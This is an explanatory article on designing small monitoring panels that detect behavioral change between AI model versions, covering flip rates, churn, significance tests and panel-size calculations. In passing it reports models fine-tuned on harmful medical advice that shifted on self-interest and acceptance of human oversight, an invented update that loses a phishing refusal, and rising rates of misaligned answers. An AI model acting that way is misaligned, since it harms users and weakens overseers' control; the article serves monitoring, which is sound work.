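# Choosing small task batteries that detect behavioral change between model versions

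## What a monitoring panel is for

A monitoring panel is a small set of tasks run on each new version of an AI model to detect changes in its behavior. Deployed models change often, and the full test suites that developers run before a first release are usually too slow or too expensive to repeat after every change. A developer may use a panel to check that an update has not damaged something unrelated. A company that builds software on another firm's model may use one to decide whether to move to the new version, and a regulator could use one to check that a model still behaves as it did when it was approved.

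Much of the expense comes from agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets 77 such tasks and allows three hours for each. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of published costs, reports that a single run of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, can cost up to $2,829. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a development cycle in which a team reruns its benchmark after each change to the prompt, the model or the scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), so a bill of several hundred dollars can recur dozens of times. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a data-analysis agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. One of the agent's central benchmarks has 519 questions and takes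 about three hours to run.

### Basic terms

An item is one task or prompt with a rule for scoring the answer, and a bank is the full set of items. The panel is the small part of the bank that the tester runs on every new version. The tester compares the new version with an earlier one, called the baseline version, which is often the last version that went through the full tests.

To choose a panel, a tester usually looks at how other models, or earlier versions of the same model, did on the whole bank. The results of these models, called calibration models, fill the response matrix, a table with one row per model, one column per item, and a right or wrong (or safe or unsafe) result in each cell. The matrix in She and Lin had 519 columns and 287 rows, each row a past run of the same agent.

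A panel can raise a false alarm, reporting a change when the tested behavior has not changed, or it can miss a real change. A test's power is the probability that it detects a change of a stated size. Richter, He and colleagues (2025) measured both false alarms and power in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They removed the safety training from three small language models by training them further, saved ten altered copies of each, and tested every copy for a change in toxic language. For one of the three, Llama 3 8B, the test caught almost 80% of the copies closest to the original within about 2,000 prompts. When they compared each model with itself, fewer than 5% of tests raised an alarm. Copies that differed more from the original took fewer prompts to catch, so any power figure depends on the size of the change.

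### Scoring, ranking and detecting change

A tester might use a panel to estimate a model's score on the full bank, to rank several models, or to detect that a new version behaves differently from the last one. The table below gives invented results for two versions on a bank of ten items, five of which form the panel. For now, we assume that each version gives the same result every time it is run on an item.

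| Item | Task | In panel? | Baseline version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add up a column of figures | yes | pass | pass |
| 2 | Translate a letter | no | pass | pass |
| 3 | Return an address in a fixed data format | no | pass | **fail** |
| 4 | Fix a bug in a short program | yes | pass | pass |
| 5 | Refuse to write a phishing email | no | pass | **fail** |
| 6 | Summarize a contract | yes | pass | pass |
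| 7 | Solve a geometry problem | no | fail | **pass** |
| 8 | Prove an inequality | yes | fail | fail |
| 9 | Answer a question in Welsh | no | fail | **pass** |
| 10 | Repair a large program | yes | fail | fail |
| | Score on the full bank | | 60% | 60% |
| | Score on the panel | | 60% | 60% |

This panel gives the exact full-bank score for both versions. It also ranks models well. A rival model that passes only items 1, 2, 4 and 7 scores 40% on both the bank and the panel, below both versions in each case. But the panel misses every change between the versions, because it includes none of the four items, out of ten, that changed. The tester sees five identical results while the new version writes phishing emails and breaks any program that expects the address in its old format.

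If item 5 replaces item 8, the panel gives the baseline version 80%, which is 20 points too high. This makes the panel a worse estimator, but it now detects the lost refusal.

Estimating a total score and detecting change call for different items. A panel estimates the total well when its items represent many others, so an item whose results vary independently of the rest adds little to the estimate. But an update can easily affect that kind of item without affecting the others.

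Most methods for choosing small panels come from work on scoring and ranking. She and Lin compared several, and the best for scoring used item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict success on an item from the model's ability and the item's properties. With 200 of the 519 questions, its estimate differed from the full score by an average of 1.03 percentage points. With 300, it reproduced the order of the agent's past runs almost exactly, at a correlation of 0.992. These results are good for scoring and ranking, but they don't show that a team could catch a one-point drop between two versions. An error of about that size could hide the drop, unless the errors for the two versions happened to be in the same direction. She and Lin write in their limitations that their measures "do not directly measure regression detection", a regression being the loss of something that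 the earlier version did correctly.

The same caution applies to the large reductions in size that people quote for compressed benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that question-and-answer benchmarks can be made 100 to 200 times smaller, and agent benchmarks 2 to 3.5 times smaller, before the ranking of the models becomes less reliable. But any one model's behavior can change a great deal without changing the ranking.

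Richter and colleagues treat detection as a separate problem. Their test takes a baseline version, a limit on false alarms, and a tolerance, which is the amount of change the tester is willing to ignore. A development team that fine-tunes its model every week might set the tolerance fairly high, while a regulator who certified a particular version might set it at zero. The tester can do all this without knowing the model's score on a full bank.

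### Forms that change can take

The easiest change to catch is a uniform shift, where the model gets slightly better or worse at everything. For example, its pass rate on each item might fall from 80% to 75%. Any panel will contain items that changed, and the average score is the right measure to watch, but it may still take many runs to distinguish the drop from chance.

A large shift on a few items is harder to detect. Suppose five items in a bank of 500 go from always passing to always failing. The full-bank score falls by one percentage point, and a random panel of 50 items will contain none of the five about 59% of the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a similar change in two open models that were fine-tuned (trained further) on subtly harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behavior, the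 overall score did not move, although the models had shifted on self-interest and on acceptance of human oversight.

Gains and losses can also cancel, as they do in the invented table. The average then stays flat, and estimating it more precisely with a larger bank would not reveal the change. This happens in practice. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three successive GPT models and found that in every comparison some items improved while others got worse.

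A model update can change the format of answers while hardly changing their content. Xu and Wu scored answers to the same 300 instruction-following prompts twice, once strictly and once with a looser rule that forgives surface formatting. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. A person reading the answers would notice almost no difference, but a program that parses them could stop working. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists broken structured output among the effects of unannounced updates, along with lower accuracy and refusals of requests that the model used to accept. The changes a panel can detect therefore depend partly on its scoring rule.

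Small panels can barely detect a change in the rate of a rare behavior. Kaplan gives the example of a model whose rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. The rate has more than doubled, which would mean a lot of bad answers over millions of conversations. But a sample of 100 answers from the new version has about a 40% chance of containing no misaligned answers, compared with about 67% for the old version.

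### Announced and silent changes

An announced release comes with a date and usually a new name, and the old version often stays available for a while, so a tester can run the two side by side. With a silent change, the tester has no date, no new name, and no old version to run. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as one that materially affects the behavior users see without a corresponding public disclosure. The model's weights (its learned numbers) may be unchanged, because a provider can also change behavior by editing the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), adjusting a safety filter, or routing some requests to a different model.

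A model's name does not reliably show whether its behavior has changed. A snapshot identifier refers to one fixed version, while an alias points to whichever version the provider currently serves under that name. The alias deepseek-chat, for example, stayed the same through ten documented releases over nineteen months. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or versioned names, but only two published a central list of which version each alias stood for. Outsiders have to trust the provider even when they use a snapshot name, because none of the nine gave them a way to confirm that the model on the server was the one in the published safety tests.

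*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports 37 suspected changes at 29 of the 189 endpoints it monitored for more than four months. An endpoint is the address at which a provider serves a particular model. The study sent each endpoint a single letter every hour and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, without checking whether any answer was right. No provider confirmed a change. Two of the companies contacted declined to share details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly, and two others did not reply. The method also reacts to new hardware or serving software, so some of the 37 may have made no difference that a user would notice. A tester can use this kind of signal to decide when to run a panel, then use the panel to find out what changed.

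To detect silent changes, the tester needs to save the baseline version's answers in advance, because that version may be gone by the time anyone suspects an update. The tester also has to run the panel on a schedule, and every run is another opportunity for a false alarm.

### Why one flipped answer proves little

Real models can give different results on the same item, unlike the versions in the invented table. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favors the most likely tokens, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely one.

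Most servers don't give repeatable answers at temperature zero, although *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that regression suites assume they do. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

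This happens because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, the last digits can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Using software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, the researchers got 1,000 identical answers, but more slowly. Users of commercial models can rarely do this. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical effects matter for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all for tokens near 0 or 1.

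If two versions each pass an item 70% of the time, a single run of each will give different results 42% of the time even though nothing has changed. Xu and Wu ran 900 items 50 times on each of their three GPT models, then drew one run at random per item and model to imitate the usual single test. Over 2,700 comparisons of one item between two models, the single runs produced 396 flips between right and wrong. A change in an item's success probability counted as reliable if it was too large for random variation between runs to explain. Only 207 of the flips matched a reliable change in the same direction, and 232 of the 457 reliable changes in the full data produced no flip at all. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports a similar comparison on smaller open models, in which single runs missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and flagged 25% of those that had not.

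Some models are also much noisier than others. *DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark of visual counting, measured how much the total score varied when the same model took the same test three times. The standard deviation was 0.19 points for GPT-6-astra in its steadiest condition and 2.47 points for Kimi-k3 in its least steady. Three repeats give only a rough estimate, but a two-point drop would be far larger than the usual variation in the first case and within it in the second. Kaplan therefore starts with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much apparent change noise alone produces.

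Running each item several times gives more consistent results but costs more. Running nine models once through nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that eight runs would cost about $320,000. A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more items and more runs of each.

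## What counts as a change: average scores and individual items

The usual way to compare two versions is to subtract one average score from the other. Let p_old be the probability that the baseline version passes an item and p_new the probability that the new version does. Over a bank of N items,

average change = (1/N) × Σ (p_new − p_old)

The tester estimates each probability from the share of runs that pass. Gains and losses enter the same sum, so they can cancel.

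### Negative flips

A negative flip is an item that the baseline version gets right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Researchers first counted negative flips in image and text classifiers, and *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extended the count to updates of large language models. With one run per item, the change in accuracy equals the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips. *MUSCLE* reports results for Llama 1 and Llama 2, both fine-tuned for HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy rose from 72.74% with Llama 1 to 72.91% with Llama 2, a gain of 0.17 points. Negative flips made up 10.27% of the items, so positive flips must have made up 10.44%, which means that about one item in five flipped.

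Published flip rates use different denominators. Echterhoff and colleagues divide by all items, while Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items the old version got right. The Llama figure becomes 14.1% under the second definition.

The difference is larger when the old version was weak. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had language models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, then compared the grades with human ones. They report that 6.7% of correct grades were lost in moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and that 21.8% would be lost in moving back. They describe these figures as shares of the starting model's correct grades, but both are evidently shares of all graded pairs, because the 15.1-point gap between them matches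 the rise in accuracy over all pairs. Llama 3 was right on only about 23% of pairs, so the update lost more than a quarter of its correct grades, even though accuracy rose steeply.

Flips also leave out items that both versions get wrong in different ways. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the answers changed.

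An item's result can differ between single runs by chance, so later studies run each item many times and count only reliable changes. Churn is the share of items that changed reliably in either direction.

### Three ways to gain two points

*Beyond the Mean*, a study by Jon-Paul Cacioli, lists three item-level patterns that can produce the same average gain. The table gives invented numbers for a bank of 100 items.

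| Pattern | Items that rise | Items that fall | Average change | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 items, from 70% to 72% | none | +2 points | about 0% |
| Concentrated | 4 items, from 20% to 70% | none | +2 points | 4% |
| Mixed | 12 items, from 20% to 70% | 8 items, from 70% to 20% | +2 points | 20% |

A tester needs to measure both the average score and churn. In the uniform case, every item has changed, but churn is close to zero because no realistic number of runs could distinguish 70% from 72% on one item. Only the average shows the gain. In the mixed case, the average shows a small improvement but does not reveal that eight items have gone from usually passing to usually failing.

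### One item through the Fisher exact test

Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by running 900 items 50 times on each model, which produced 135,000 answers. The items were 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and all 300 prompts from IFBench, a test of following exact instructions. They changed only the model's name between models. They used the Fisher exact test to decide whether an item's results had changed.

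Suppose the baseline version passes an item in 45 of 50 runs and the new version in 35. There are 20 failures in 100 runs, 5 from the baseline version and 15 from the new one. If the version made no difference, the 20 failures would be scattered at random over the 100 runs. The chance that exactly k of them belong to the baseline version would be

C(50, k) × C(50, 20 − k) / C(100, 20)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 5 this is 0.0089. Adding the even more lopsided splits, k = 0 to 4, gives 0.0114. Doubling that to include equally lopsided splits in the other direction gives 0.023. This is the p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if nothing had changed.

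For one item, many testers would accept a p-value of 0.023 as evidence of a change. But a tester who applies a 5% limit to 300 unchanged items can expect up to 15 false alarms. Xu and Wu therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. The procedure sorts the p-values of all m items from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank r whose p-value is no larger than 0.05 × r/m. It flags the items up to and including that rank. With 300 items, a p-value of 0.023 passes only if nearly half the items have p-values that small, so the item in the example would not normally count as changed. If the new version had passed 30 runs instead of 35, the p-value would be about 0.001, and six items with p-values that low would be enough for the procedure to flag them.

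Xu and Wu also required the pass rate to move by at least 20 percentage points. They called an item practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for its change lay entirely within 20 points of zero, and inconclusive if it met neither standard.

### What changed between three GPT models

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Average change (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Churn | Practically equivalent | Inconclusive |
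|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 13.2% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 19.7% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 12.0% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 24.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 57.0% | 23.0% |
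| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 15.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% |
| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 24.0% | 54.3% | 21.7% |

The average score rose in six of the nine comparisons, but between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items in those six got reliably worse. In the three comparisons where the average fell, between 6.7% and 10.7% of the items got reliably better.

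Changes can also reverse from one release to the next. On Omni-MATH, 23% of the items changed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and 24% between GPT-5.5 and Sol, but only 15% between GPT-5.4 and Sol. A team that skipped GPT-5.5 would have seen far fewer changes than one that took both updates.

The results depend little on the 20-point threshold. Lowering it to 10 points raises churn by at most two points in any comparison, because shifts smaller than 20 points are rarely significant with 50 runs. The inconclusive items, up to a quarter of IFBench, may therefore include many real changes that 50 runs are too few to confirm.

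As a check, Xu and Wu built a permutation null, an estimate of how much change the method would report if the versions were identical. For each item, they pooled the 100 results from two models and split them at random into two groups of 50, then reran the whole analysis. They did this 1,000 times, and the 95th percentile of churn was 0.0% in every comparison. The Benjamini-Hochberg step nearly guarantees this result, because it flags nothing in at least 95% of cases when no item has changed. The check therefore confirms that the method works as designed but adds little evidence beyond the tests themselves. When some items have changed, up to about 5% of the flagged items may still be false positives, which would be roughly 23 of the 457 flagged in the nine comparisons.

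Churn on an ordinary workload is unlikely to be the same, because Xu and Wu screened eleven benchmarks and chose ones with many items that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. They rejected MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, where only 2 of 30 sampled items were of this kind. An item that every version always passes can't contribute to churn, so a bank full of such items would have given lower figures.

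### Strict and loose scoring

The drop in IFBench score between GPT-5.5 and Sol depends almost entirely on the scoring rule. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which attaches constraints to ordinary requests, such as a 2:1 ratio of declarative sentences to questions. A short program checks each of the 58 kinds of constraint.

Such a checker can fail an answer that a person would accept. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an email that has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type break the match. The paper therefore adds a loose score to the strict one. The loose rule tests the original answer and seven variants, made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line,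 or any combination of these. The answer passes if any version does.

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sol scored 62.8%, 64.6% and 60.7% on the strict rule, and about 69.1%, 69.7% and 69.7% on the loose rule. The drop in strict score from GPT-5.5 to Sol came almost entirely from format failures, which rose from 771 to 1,352 out of 15,000 answers, while wrong answers rose only from 4,528 to 4,534.

Zhou and colleagues warn that the loose score can pass answers that break their instructions. For example, deleting the first line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit. They recommend the loose score as a complement to the strict score.

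The choice of rule can reverse the direction of a change. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 fifty easy programming problems and asked for code only. The share of answers that ran and passed as written fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. The June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks. Once the researchers removed the extra text, its score was 70%, against 52% for March.

The choice of items can also determine whether a model appears to have lost an ability. Chen and colleagues also asked whether given numbers were prime, at first using only primes, and found a large drop in accuracy. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to their paper, added 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30. Across both kinds of number, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Testing only primes had made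 a change in guessing habit look like a loss of skill. Chen and colleagues' fuller set, half primes and half ordinary composites, still showed a drop from 84.0% to 51.1%. Many ordinary composites are even or end in 5, and the March version could recognize those.

### The reliable change index

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli measured churn with the reliable change index, a method from clinical psychology that Jacobson and Truax published in 1991. Therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's measurement error. Cacioli treats each test item as a patient and repeated runs as repeated measurements. The study covers two updates of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to 3. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times at temperature 0.7.

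1. For each item, find the share of the ten runs that each version passes.
2. Estimate the reliability, r, of these shares. Cacioli split the ten runs at random into two sets of five, correlated the two sets across all items, and corrected for the smaller number of runs. The median over 1,000 splits was 0.973 for Llama 3 and 0.966 for Llama 3.1.
3. Convert r into a standard error for each version, SD × √(1 − r), where SD is the standard deviation of the shares across items. The results were 0.058 and 0.062.
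4. Combine the two into the standard error of a difference, √(0.058² + 0.062²) = 0.085.
5. Divide each item's change by 0.085. A result above 1.96 is a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 is a reliable deterioration.

The smallest change that counts is 1.96 × 0.085, or about 0.167. Ten runs give shares in steps of 0.1, so an item counts as changed when the two versions differ by at least two passes out of ten. The same is true of the Qwen pair.

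A difference of two passes between sets of ten runs is a low bar for change. Two sets will differ by at least that much about half the time if an item's true pass rate stays at 50%, and about a quarter of the time if it stays at 90%. The bar is low because the index applies one standard error to every item, and the many items that a model always passes or always fails pull that standard error down. Cacioli found that even more items counted as reliably changed when using separate standard errors by difficulty, and considers the single one conservative, but it is too lenient for items with pass rates near 50%.

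The reported churn was 21.3% for Llama, whose average rose by 1.6 points, and 28.0% for Qwen, whose average rose by 2.8. In Cacioli's comparison on the Llama pair at temperature zero, single runs missed 42% of the changed items (179 of 425), though some of these may be false changes from the index itself. The 25% in the abstract is the share of single-run flips that fell on unchanged items (83 of 329). The abstract wrongly describes it as the share of unchanged items that flipped, which was only about 5%. Xu and Wu's stricter test, with a miss rate of 51%, is better evidence that single runs miss many changes.

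Cacioli excluded 52% of the items for Llama and 67% for Qwen as uninformative because both versions had pass rates of exactly 0% or 100% on them. Of the items that remained for Qwen, 86% had changed. Churn therefore depends heavily on whether the tester divides the number of changed items by the whole bank or only by the items that remained.

Regression toward the mean explains part of the pattern. An item that scores very low in one set of runs often does so partly by chance, and it has little room to fall further, so its score tends to rise the next time. Items near the top tend to fall for the same reasons. Of the 454 items that Llama 3 passed at most 20% of the time, 163 improved and none deteriorated. Of the 187 that it passed at least 80% of the time, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Cacioli argues that regression can't be the whole explanation, because Llama got worse at physics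 while Qwen got worse at law. That is reasonable, though subjects with different starting scores would also regress by different amounts.

For Qwen, 306 items improved, just above the permutation null's 95th percentile of 299, while 254 deteriorated, which is within what the null could produce. Tossing a coin for the direction of each of Qwen's 560 changed items would give the same 95th percentile. This suggests that the shuffling swapped all ten runs of an item together, which keeps the size of every change and randomizes only its direction. A null of this kind can show that gains outnumber losses, but it can't show whether churn exceeds noise, so it can't establish that the losses were noise. Xu and Wu's shuffling mixed the individual runs, so it did test whether churn exceeded noise.

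The Llama figures are also inconsistent. Churn of 21.3% means 426 items, about 220 better and 206 worse, but the comparison with the null uses 321 and 270. The null's limit was 229, so only 321 and 270 exceed it. The study is useful for its method and for showing large movements in both directions, but its 21% and 28% figures are rough.

### Does churn matter if the average improves?

Some users, such as those who ask a chatbot different questions every day, will get more right answers from a version with a higher average and have no reason to care that it fails a particular benchmark question its predecessor passed. The new version may also still have the ability to answer that question. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguishes a model's capabilities from its behavior in response to a given prompt, and a new prompt can sometimes recover an ability that an update seems to have removed.

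The same article points out that this is little comfort to people who have built prompts and software around the old behavior, because these may stop working. People also learn when to trust a system. In the experiments of *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), participants worked with an AI named Marvin to label objects as defective or not. When an update made Marvin more accurate but introduced errors where it had been reliable, the team's performance fell. Updates that kept the old pattern of errors improved performance. Echterhoff and colleagues extend the argument to wrong answers, since users may have learned to work around familiar mistakes.

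Both positions fit into one formula. If w is the weight of a task to a particular user, combining how often it comes up with how much a failure costs, then the value of an update to that user is

Σ w × (p_new − p_old)

The average score is the special case in which every item has the same weight. Equal weights roughly suit someone with broad and varied needs, but not a company that uses a model for three tasks or a developer for whom one lost refusal outweighs many solved geometry problems. The formula leaves out the additional effort of relearning.

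A public average may therefore move in the opposite direction from a given user's results. Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini as a judge of search results. On one of their datasets, agreement with human grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with a prompt for a direct grade, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with a prompt built around a list of questions. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that Sol scored 3.7 points below GPT-5.5 on 711 private business workflows, although it led on most public agent tests.

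If the old version is still available, a user could in principle keep the new version's gains and avoid some of its losses by sending risky requests to the old one, but it is hard to know which requests are risky. Sheng and Lu tried to predict negative flips in open models from signals such as the new version's confidence and the distance between the two versions' probabilities. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No signal worked best for every task or every update.

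## How small a change a panel can detect, in one comparison and across many releases

A panel is a sample of the bank, so its score can move by chance even when two versions are equally good on the whole bank. The size of this chance movement depends mainly on how many items flip between the versions, and it limits how small a change the panel can reliably detect.

### The paired comparison

Suppose a tester runs the same n items once on each version. A share b of the items goes from right to wrong and a share c from wrong to right, so the score changes by d = c − b. To find how much d varies by chance, give each item a value of −1 if the new version loses it, +1 if the new version gains it, and 0 if the result stays the same. The average of these values is d. The average of their squares is b + c, because every flipped item contributes 1. The variance is the average square minus the square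 of the average:

variance per item = b + c − d²

The standard error of d, which is its typical chance error, is √((b + c − d²) / n). A tester who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate reports a change when d is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a real change to pass that limit 80% of the time, it has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Setting d equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the size of the panel:

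n = 7.84 × (b + c − d²) / d²

If 20% of items flip, detecting a 4-point change takes 7.84 × 0.1984 / 0.0016, or about 970 items. A panel of 100 items can detect only changes of about 12 points or more, such as 16 items lost and 4 gained. The table gives the smallest detectable change, in points, for other cases.

| Items in panel | 10% of items flip | 20% flip | 40% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 | 12.1 | 17.1 |
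| 250 | 5.5 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| 500 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.6 |

A flip rate of 20% is realistic. Echterhoff and colleagues compared two Llama versions on HellaSwag and found that they differed on 20.7% of items, while accuracy rose by 0.17 percentage points. By this formula, a panel would need about 560,000 items to reliably detect a gain that small.

The calculation assumes both versions answered the same items. A tester who has only two total scores, say 73% and 69%, must treat them as independent and would need about 2,000 items instead of 970. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models compressed to run faster. Accuracy in such tests is usually near 50% and about 10% of items flip, so ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

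They use an exact form of McNemar's test (1947), which looks only at the flipped items. If the versions are equally good, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain. Suppose 20 of 100 items flip. Chance alone would produce 15 or more losses about 2% of the time and 14 or more about 6% of the time, so a test for losses at the 5% level requires at least 15. If the true rates are 16% lost and 4% gained, 20 flips will include at least 15 losses about 80% of the time, which agrees with the 12 points in the table.

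Items that never flip have no effect on this test. If a tester removes the half of the bank that never flips, the flip rate and the change both double, so the test has the same power with half as many items. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip, and they cut the MMLU-Pro benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the flips. This is reasonable for compression, which changes a model only slightly, but a retrained model may fail an item that never flipped before.

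Kübler and colleagues also report that they can use their tests to attribute observed drops as small as 0.3 points to real degradation. No small panel could do that, because with 10% of items flipping, a panel would need about 87,000 items to detect a 0.3-point drop 80% of the time.

### More items or more runs

Some items flip because the update made them easier or harder, and others flip because their results vary from run to run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two causes, and much of the later work on error bars for language models builds on that paper. If the tester runs each of n items K times on each version,

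standard error of d = √((V + W/K) / n)

Here V is the variance across items in the true change, p_new − p_old. W is the run-to-run variance, the average of p(1 − p) over the items, summed over the two versions. With one run per item, V + W equals b + c − d², so the formula matches the earlier one. Adding items reduces the error from both V and W, while adding runs per item reduces only the error from W.

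One of Miller's examples overstates the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference. It gives 969, but the number should be about 727, because V should be 1/12 instead of 1/9. The example assumes zero run-to-run variance, scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 for each model, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores. Under these assumptions, each model's scores have a variance of 1/12, and so does the difference between them. Miller concludes from the example that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

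V matters for a claim about the whole bank, because other items might have changed differently from the ones in the panel. The standard error for a claim about only the panel's items is √(W / nK), which does not include V. The table below uses invented values, V = 0.05 and W = 0.15, which correspond to about 20% of items flipping in single runs, and assumes a random panel from a very large bank.

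| Design | Runs per version | Smallest detectable change in these exact items | Smallest detectable change in the whole bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, once each | 100 | 10.8 points | 12.5 points |
| 100 items, ten times each | 1,000 | 3.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 1,000 items, once each | 1,000 | 3.4 points | 4.0 points |

For a fixed number of runs, using more items is never worse than repeating items, as long as new items take no extra effort to prepare. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives a correction for a panel of M items drawn at random from a bank of N: multiply the V part of the variance by 1 − M/N. When the panel includes the whole bank, that part is zero, and only repeat runs can reduce the error further.

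A company that depends on 40 particular tasks needs a claim about those tasks and should run them repeatedly. A developer who treats the panel as a sample of the bank needs a claim about the whole bank, and these formulas support that claim only if the items were drawn at random, not picked by hand or with an algorithm.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run variance, W, usually exceeded V. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points to be significantly different when the analysis ignored pairing and used one run per problem. Pairing reduced this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 times the threshold.

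Wang also gives a way to estimate the noise before running anything. For single runs, the standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n). At an accuracy of 73%, p(1 − p) is 0.197, close to 0.207, the share of items that flipped between the two Llama versions.

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, measured the trade-off at equal cost. They studied an agent that searches for documents, reads them and answers a question, and they compared two ways of planning its searches. Each of three test designs used about 34 million tokens:

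| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

Ning and colleagues got the most precision per token by using more questions. The advantage over repeating answers was uncertain when measured in money, partly because a repeated answer can use the same documents without a new search. These results are compatible with Wang's, because repeats help most when the set of questions is fixed, and Ning and colleagues had more questions available.

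*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) considers a third use of the budget, rewording the prompts. In its MMLU experiment, differences between items made up about 80% of the error variance. The best plan added items until it had used all 200, then added reworded prompts. A plan that only added items stopped improving once it ran out of them.

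Lowering the temperature can reduce W, but much of that variance can reappear in V. An item that passes 60% of the time at normal temperature may always pass at temperature zero, and one that passes 40% of the time may always fail, so the differences between items grow. Ning and colleagues found that temperature zero cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4% but left the standard error almost unchanged, at 2.38 points compared with 2.36. Miller advises against lowering the temperature partly because it also changes the behavior the tester wants to measure.

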